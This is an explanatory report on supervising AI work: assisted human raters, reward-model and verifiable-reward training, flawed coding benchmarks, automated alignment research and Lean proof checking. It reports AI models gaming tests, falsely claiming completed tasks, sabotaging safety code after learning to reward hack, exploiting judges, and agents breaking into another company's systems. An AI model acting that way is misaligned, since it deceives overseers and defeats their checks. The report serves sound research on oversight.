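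Raters relied too heavily on the AI despite warnings. Every assisted group knew that the AI could be wrong, and the interface displayed a reminder beside the AI's findings. In a further test, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the AI had misjudged.

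The benefit of showing evidence is less certain than the harm from showing verdicts. Showing evidence was the only one of nine forms of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low.

### When raters gained experience

Practice also makes the 91.3% figure hard to interpret. To collect enough votes for each sentence, Jain and colleagues opened that run to everyone who had taken part before. Individual raters who saw evidence were right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters in the earlier comparison. Some of that difference probably came from practice.

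A later round supports this. Unassisted raters from the same pool, now more experienced, were right 82.7% of the time on all 1,918 sentences and 74.1% on the uncertain ones, almost as often as the earlier group with evidence. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence scores, were right on 70.0% of the uncertain sentences, significantly fewer than unassisted raters.

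Dividing the work between people and the AI rater was still worthwhile. Using the majority vote of unassisted raters for the sentences the AI was unsure about gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, and showing those raters evidence raised it only to 90.5%. The more reliable DeepMind finding is therefore that people could correct an AI rater where it was unsure. Assistance may still help new raters, but a developer would have to keep testing whether it does as they improve.

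Showing reviewers a recommendation can still improve their accuracy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant for courts that review debt claims when the defendant has not responded. Each case has about 55 pages of documents and must meet several legal requirements. The assistant recommends whether each requirement is met and highlights the supporting passages in the documents. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were, on average, 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement. The largest gains came on requirements that involved a lot of searching.

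The results may differ from DeepMind's because a citation answered more of the reviewer's question in the legal task. A highlighted passage can show directly that a sworn declaration is missing a date or an amount. For a disputed factual sentence, a rater also has to decide whether the source is reliable and whether it supports the exact wording. The DeepMind comparison also used only sentences on which the AI had low confidence, while the law students reviewed ordinary cases.

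### How typical these results are

The pattern in these studies is common in research on human-AI teams. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments on tasks such as diagnosis and spotting fake reviews. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare results on different scales. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

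The team's performance depended most on whether the people or the AI did better alone. The team outperformed the people by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. The review describes experiments by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues that show both cases, using the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. The results probably differed because people who know a task well can also tell when the AI is wrong.

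Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the teams, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Very few experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, although the review's results suggest that this could work better. DeepMind succeeded with a similar idea, sending only uncertain sentences to people.

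Most of those experiments used older AI systems, but research on generative AI shows the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers. Teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways that could explain this. The researchers checked the agents' work only on small samples.

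Teams might do better if people could learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the studies behind the 2024 review. AI explanations were associated with gains over the better of the person or the AI working alone when participants were told whether their answers were right, and with losses when they weren't. Bowman and colleagues gave such feedback, but their participants' accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the work to the second. Developers can give raters feedback on questions with known answers, but what raters learn from it may not apply to work that nobody can yet check.

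These experiments show fairly clearly that, on average, raters judge better with AI help than without it, especially when they know little about the task and can check the evidence. The benefit can disappear as raters gain experience, and showing them an unreliable verdict can make their judgments worse than they would be alone.

Whether people and AI together judge better than the AI alone depends on how the work is divided. When the AI is the better judge and a person decides every case, the team usually does worse than the AI. Jain and colleagues found that even with assistance, people who judged all the sentences could not match their AI rater. The combination did better when people judged only the cases where the AI was weak, or when they removed false alarms from a critic's review. Both arrangements depend on people having some ability the AI lacks, and the team's advantage will shrink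 if AI raters improve faster than people do on those cases. Jain and colleagues expect people to keep a role in judgments about human values.

### What happens when training begins

These results do not settle whether the gain would last in training, because people judged outputs that were fixed in advance. Bowman and colleagues never updated their model. Jain and colleagues used sentences that Gemini had written in late 2023 and early 2024. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would train one model on ratings made with a critic's help and another on ratings made without it, then compare the programs the models write. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They also warn that critics could introduce consistent biases, which training might reinforce.

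In the DeepMind figures, the system still made about 167 mistakes when people with evidence judged the sentences the AI rater was unsure about. About 125 of these mistakes were on sentences the AI rater was confident about, so no person would have seen them. A model trained on these labels would gain nothing by avoiding such errors and might learn to make more of them. A developer could also have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts, but this would catch the problem only if those people can recognize the errors.

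It is also unclear whether critics can keep up with the models they review. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites William Saunders and colleagues, who found that larger models write better criticism but produce work that is harder to criticize. Assistance would keep working only if criticism improved at least as much as the work became harder to criticize.

Researchers have begun to train models through debate, with AI judges instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticizes it, and the first replies before a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made a model more accurate at mathematics,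 but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. People have different weaknesses from AI judges, so a training experiment with human raters could turn out differently.

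## Training in which a tool's verdict is the reward

Most experiments on assisted raters do not train a model on the raters' judgments. In mathematics and programming, developers have trained models on verifiable rewards, without a human rater. This training provides the best evidence so far of what happens to feedback once a model learns from it.

### How the training works

A developer needs many problems and an automatic way to check the answers, such as a known solution to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. Training works much as it does with a reward model, except that the model being trained writes several answers to each problem and the checker's pass or fail replaces the reward model's score.

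Yang and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer with the others in its group. If r is the reward for one answer, then

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight scheduling programs and two of them pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one program passes, its advantage is +2.65, so the algorithm reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

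Training on a tool's verdict can make a model more capable than its raters because nobody has to recognize good work. The hurried rater in the scheduling example missed the fault, but a checker can run both programs on thousands of inputs, including the rare ones that expose it. A model that writes a correct program once in eight attempts can learn to do so regularly, even if no rater could have picked out the correct one. Its progress depends on the quality of the checks and on a supply of problems that it can sometimes solve.

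The checker usually examines only the final result, so a calculation in which two mistakes cancel out still gets the full reward. With formal proofs, the checker examines every step.

### When the checker becomes the target

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what the developers wanted the reward to measure. A gap in a checker that hardly matters for grading finished work can matter a great deal in training. Suppose a model honestly attempts hard problems 99% of the time, and 20% of those attempts pass. The other 1% of the time, it takes a shortcut that the checker always wrongly accepts. At this point, only about 5% of the passing answers are false.

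Suppose, as a simplification, that each round of training multiplies the model's use of each approach in proportion to how often that approach passes. The shortcut passes five times as often as honest work, so the odds of the model taking it rise fivefold each round. After three rounds, the model takes the shortcut more than half the time. If honest attempts passed 95% of the time, reaching that point would take about 90 rounds. The example ignores that honest attempts also improve with training, but it shows why the danger is greatest on problems the model finds hard.

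Irving told 80,000 Hours that if a program for the board game Go is trained only to beat one weak opponent, it quickly learns moves that work against that opponent but that a strong player would punish. It keeps winning in training but loses badly to anyone better. Irving, who used to be a decent amateur player, noticed that his own game got worse when he played too often against much weaker people. He thinks the same thing happens with any reward of limited strength, so that a model optimized against it for long enough earns high reward while doing the real task badly.

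### How often models hack coding tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on tasks that involve tools, found exploit rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models still completed 86% and 89% of the tasks, so a model can do well without exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether cheating spreads from one kind of problem to another. After training on verifiable rewards in a small test environment, three models with seven or eight billion parameters also cheated on programming-interview problems from LeetCode. Of their LeetCode answers that passed the visible tests, 10% to 14% did so by cheating.

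Difficulty and ambiguity both make reward hacking more common. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more of it on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times on each of 20 tasks and recorded apparent reward hacking on 18 of the tasks. More models tended to do it on the harder tasks. Some of these cases are debatable. On one task, the researchers examined the behavior they had counted and found that it looked more like ordinary engineering.

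The highest rates come from coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' reports, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task 29% of the time. Such tasks are artificial, but a training set with faulty tests will contain some by accident.

Developers have had some success in reducing reward hacking. *EvilGenie* found that it trended downward among Anthropic's reasoning models, and *Coding or Cheating?* concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. However, *EvilGenie* could not rule out that the behavior had only moved to harder tasks. That explanation fits the 45% rate for Opus 4.7, which is a later model than the ones with no exploits in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

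### What else a model learns from hacking

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can lead to much broader misbehavior than writing bad code. They gave a model documents that described reward hacking, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew could be hacked. As the model learned to hack the tasks, it also did worse on tests for unrelated kinds of misbehavior, which the training had not rewarded. In one test, the model worked on code for AI safety research and tried to sabotage it 12% of the time.

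Ordinary training on conversations then made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Changing the training instructions to present the hacks as acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still learned to hack, but it showed much less of the other misbehavior. One explanation is that cheating teaches a model to be a rule-breaker only when the cheating goes against its instructions.

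*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar pattern. Misalignment rose as models learned to reward hack, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. When the instructions permitted hacking, misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never hacked. The researchers also trained a model on documents written to make it believe that hacking is compatible with good behavior. The model expressed this belief even under hostile questioning, but the belief did not protect it from becoming misaligned.

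In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage bad behavior, but it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

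### Tests that accept bad work and reject good work

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, shows how hard it is to write a good checker. It consists of 500 reported problems from open-source projects. A model receives a problem's description and the code, and its solution must pass hidden tests, some of which come from the project's original fix. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

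OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82), which is at least 16% of the 500 problems in the whole set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

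In training, a test like this rewards only solutions that happen to match the hidden detail, and all the honest solutions fail. A model may match the detail because it has seen the original fix. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the fixes or problem descriptions from memory, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. A faulty test can therefore reward memory or a shortcut instead of honest work.

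OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass. Human reviewers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little, compared with 4.1% in a review by AI agents under human supervision. If the humans were right, the supervised agents missed many of the gaps that a model could learn to exploit in training.

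Code that passes good tests may still not be good enough to accept. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. They approved only 68% of a sample of human changes that the projects had accepted, so METR adjusted for their strictness. Even after that adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Their reasons for rejecting changes ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or failed to solve the problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what AI can do.

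METR also checked 31 changes that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected solution on only one of 27 problems. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing. As models improve, faulty tests probably account for a growing share of the failures that remain.

One response is to measure directly whether maintainers would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented a benchmark that does this by combining hidden tests with criteria that maintainers write for each task, on matters such as style and the project's conventions. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version, in which a change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Some criteria check for thoroughness. For example, if a bug appears in two places and the request mentions only one, a thorough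 programmer fixes both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Checks like these take a long time to write. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, and they could not simply copy the projects' own solutions. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project had accepted, and an AI agent found a security hole in one accepted change. Anyone who wanted thousands of training problems of this quality would need a lot of expert time, or AI help in writing the checks, which could bring back shared blind spots.

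### Automated researchers with a measurable goal

Training against a checker can also produce improvements that hold up outside that checker. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on alignment research. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior that public benchmarks measure. For each one, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and reading one another's results. The table shows how much the best method improved the model's score, as a share of the gap between its untrained score and a perfect score.

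| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% |
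| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or covertly to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

A benchmark could replace a human judge here because the researchers had already used their judgment to choose and design the measurements. They inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. They also made the score difficult to raise without a real improvement. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure in different ways, and the overall score was their geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, rather than the 53%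 an ordinary average would give. The agents never saw the test questions, and the computer system blocked all access to one further benchmark.

On this held-out benchmark, the top method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the failures in audits where another AI model invented new situations. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Using a variety of checks therefore seems to matter, as one would expect if each check misses different things.

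For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This is a weak comparison, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' result. The agents cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for the human researchers.

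The study also illustrates how optimization can push losses close to the limit a check allows. To protect the models' general abilities, the researchers rejected methods that caused a statistically significant drop on any of three standard tests. The instruction-following test used 200 questions, so the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The agents may not have aimed for this, but their own score did not penalize it.

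A separate monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could do more damage.

Gains on one measurable target do not always carry over to other tasks or to production. In an earlier experiment by Anthropic, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on new coding tasks, where 1 means doing as well as training on correct labels. The Decoder reported that the benefit disappeared in production. The newer study includes an early test closer to production, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It raised the unfinished model's score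 on an AI-run audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

When a tool can check the work well, the gain from better feedback can last while developers train a stronger model against that feedback. It lasts as long as the checks are varied, some are kept out of training, and people keep fixing the gaps that training exposes. A rising reward is poor evidence that these conditions hold, because reward hacking raises it too. It is still an open question whether the gain lasts when the feedback comes from people rating with AI assistance.

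### Where human judgment is the only check

Chen and colleagues chose failures that have benchmarks partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automated research is dangerous where flawed human judgment is the only check. The most important task of this kind is deciding whether the next model is safe enough to use. A company cannot test a powerful model by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much that evidence shows about the real system.

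Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten papers by AI agents each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions. The overall conclusion can therefore be far too confident even if no paper contains a visible mistake.

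Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI errors to be harder for reviewers to spot because they are unlike human ones. For instance, an agent might put the purpose of a secret test in a file name that the tested model can read, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes, but this one might be discovered only after the company had deployed a dangerous model.

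Methods such as debate could split these judgments into smaller ones, but someone would still have to decide, for example, how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one. Splitting helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, and nobody has yet shown how often they do in alignment research.

The automated researchers worked only where a benchmark existed, so their results do not refute this argument. The results do suggest that the problem applies to only part of alignment research. Much of that research consists of trying many fixes for a known failure, which agents can do cheaply. People would still have to notice new failures and decide whether a benchmark measures the right thing.

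### Whether skill spreads to open-ended work

Developers would have less need to check open-ended work directly if models trained on checkable tasks also became good at everything else. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he expects skill at fuzzier tasks, such as intuition and loose planning, to lag behind, but not by years. He does not think this requires a sudden leap in generalization. He believes that companies already train models on AI critiques of the models' work as well as on verifiable rewards, and that they learn from customers' use what data is missing, then buy or generate it. The range of tasks that models do well would widen step by step, although Irving thinks that AI critiques eventually become unreliable as tasks get fuzzier.

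By contrast, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). If they are right, training with verifiable rewards will mostly improve AI at the work that was already easiest to supervise.

Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as open-ended. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, point out that models write well even though writing has no automatic checker. They attribute this to direct training on human and AI feedback, which works because people can tell good writing from bad. This supports Irving's forecast for tasks that people can judge, but not for tasks they systematically misjudge.

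When developers can't check a task, they might train a model on a related task that they can check. For example, to teach a model to design experiments that reveal dishonesty, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't measure honesty reliably, the model could become excellent at predicting their results and still design bad experiments. Nobody could measure this failure directly without a better way to judge the experiments.

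Irving is also less confident that good behavior will carry over to new tasks than that skill will. He recalled that Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind model, had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the researchers trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. Later models generalize better, but he thinks companies rely on this too much.

The measurements so far do not settle the disagreement. In METR's study, the share of AI changes that maintainers would accept grew about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, which would fit a widening gap. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Maintainers can judge whether code is good, but tasks on which experts' own judgment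 is unreliable have no comparable standard for measuring progress.

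## Proof checkers and results beyond unaided human review

The maintainers who reviewed AI-written code for METR had to understand it before they could judge it. But in mathematics, a person can confirm that a model has proved a theorem without understanding the proof, as long as it is a formal proof, in which every step is small enough for a computer to check. In 2026, AI systems wrote formal proofs of conjectures that specialists had worked on for years without success. These are the clearest cases so far of a weak supervisor certifying the work of a stronger system.

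### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A user gives it a statement and a proof, both in Lean's own programming language. Take the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. In words, if m is twice some number a, and n is twice some number b, then m + n is twice some number c. In Lean, the statement is:

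```
theorem even_add_even (m n : ℕ)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the whole numbers from zero up, and ∃ means "there is". The assumptions come before the last colon and the conclusion after it.

To prove the statement, let c be a + b. Replacing m with 2a and n with 2b turns m + n into 2a + 2b, which equals 2(a + b) by the distributive law. Each step applies a fixed rule or a theorem that Lean has already checked. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. If c were a instead, the last step would require 2a + 2b to equal 2a, and the kernel would reject the proof. Longer proofs can also cite mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

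The kernel applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof, even if it was a model that worked by guesswork or tried to deceive its supervisor. Eloquence doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof, though it might help a model win over a human judge in a debate. The supervisor only has to read the theorem's statement, check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and run the checker.

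Running a proof checker can take more computing power than a reviewer has. In September, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It had asked Kevin Buzzard, a formalization expert at Imperial College London, to look at the code. Buzzard recalls in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his computer ran out of memory, and that he could check the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

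The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because the kernel was missing a check, which the developers added an hour after someone reported the bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that an outdated version of a separately written kernel also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug. A third kernel had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design. As with panels of AI judges, adding a second checker helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first.

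Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four that users can now run alongside the official one. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a formal proof that the kernel's rules cannot lead to a contradiction. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and bugs in the software that runs the kernel could still cause errors. A false proof would now have to pass several different programs, which is much harder than passing one.

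### Three proofs from 2026

Many optimization problems take too long to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximate solutions. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for a large group of these problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is at least as hard as any problem in NP. OpenAI published an AI-written proof on October 6, along with hundreds of other results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

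The proof came with a Lean version, but a day later the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the newly released proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof of the conjecture for years. After a first look, she said the paper was impossible to read without AI help, and she had one of OpenAI's models gather the paper's scattered claims about a central component. She could tell that the proof relied on a strange new recursive construction, but at that point the Lean check was the main reason to believe the result.

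Readers made faster progress with a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs, except on a small share of inputs. A research system that the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran on a non-public Anthropic model found a complete proof on the third day. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), Lean accepted that proof and a later, improved version. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter explanation for experts.

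Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, believed the proof before he understood it himself, because Lean had checked it and human experts had understood it (Aaronson 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). He had heard about the proof several weeks before it was announced on November 6, and the experts' explanation was available within days of the announcement, so they seem to have taken weeks or a few months to understand the proof.

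People understand the first half of OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication much better than the second. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. OpenAI proved in October that about n^2.25 are enough, and in November that no method can do better for large n. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method. Three groups have since proved or extended the October result in their own ways. The November proof is 111 pages long and depends on other new papers. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, found no public assessment of it by a specialist as of November 30. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had not expected such a proof to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP.

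The formal version covers less than the paper. It states that the exponent is exactly 9/4 for programs that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper also allows division and gives a bound for every table size. The gap is small because an older theorem shows that division doesn't change the exponent in most settings. Maier could read the formal statement because it is short, and a tool called Comparator can confirm that a proof establishes exactly that statement from Lean's three standard axioms. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, December 5, 2026) reported that two different kernels had accepted an independent rebuild of OpenAI's code.

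A checked proof can still contain results that nobody has noticed. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that OpenAI overlooked a second major result in the November paper until two outside mathematicians found it. The result concerns how large a circuit must be to tell whether all the items in a list are different.

### How reliable the checks have been

Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by November 20, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof. Several results without one had failed, including three OpenAI algebraic geometry papers with a sign error. The record covers only a few months, and for many of the papers nobody had yet checked whether the Lean statement matched the theorem in the paper.

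Formal checking also finds mistakes that human reviewers miss. The AI startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. After corrections, the argument grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal check confirmed it only in November 2026. Both cases appear in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI.

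Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much work for mathematicians to check most mathematics this way. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

Human understanding has not sped up in the same way. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models in November, is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out its ideas. They can use the theorem in the meantime, but they may not know which of the proof's methods would work on other problems.

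### Proving that software is safe

The same approach works for programs, because a statement such as "this program never reads beyond the end of its input" can also be a theorem. If bugs make the statement false, it has no proof, so a model trying to prove it would first have to fix the bugs.

Suppose a model writes a proof that single-threaded test programs built from a software library (code that other programs use) cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error occurs, for example, when a message is labeled as 500 bytes long but contains only 20, and the program reads past the end into memory that holds something else. Attackers can use such errors to steal data or take control of a computer. The proof covers every input up to the set size, which testers could never do by trying them one by one, because there are about 10⁴⁸ different messages of 20 bytes.

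The property does not cover longer inputs, multithreaded programs, or other programs that use the library. It also does not require the library to compute anything correctly. A function that always returned zero would satisfy the property, because it would never cause a memory error.

A proof can establish far more than the absence of certain crashes. Researchers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, and proved that its code behaves as a detailed description of the whole system requires. Calling a program "verified" therefore means little without a list of the properties proved.

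### What a specification can leave out

The kernel can check that a proof establishes the specification (the written statement of what the program or theorem must satisfy), but not that the specification matches what people wanted.

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and its specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof of this is short and correct, so every kernel would accept it. The company can add requirements, but the next few attempts still leave gaps. The table shows what a bad program could return for the list 2, 2, 1 as the company adds each requirement to the earlier ones.

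| Requirement added | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It has as many items as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains the same values as the input | 1, 1, 2 |
| Each value appears as often as in the input | None |

Only 1, 2, 2 meets all four requirements. The specification still doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that tried every possible order until it found the right one would satisfy it, but a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. If the company used the program to sort customer records by date, the specification would also need to cover the order of records with the same date.

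Rewarding a model for proving programs correct may lead it to exploit gaps in the specification, just as a coding model may exploit incomplete tests. Unlike tests, a proof covers every input, so all the remaining risk is in the specification. People can read a specification with four requirements much faster than they can review a long program.

### Whether formal statements match the intended ones

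Fermat's Last Theorem is that no two positive whole numbers raised to the same power above 2 add up to another whole number raised to that power. Buzzard shows how easily a translation of it can go wrong. In slightly different notation from his, a natural first attempt in Lean is:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Here ∀ means "for every". The statement is false because ℕ includes zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which is easy to overlook. Adding the conditions x > 0 and y > 0 fixes it. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false version. Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous because someone can then prove the wrong statement.

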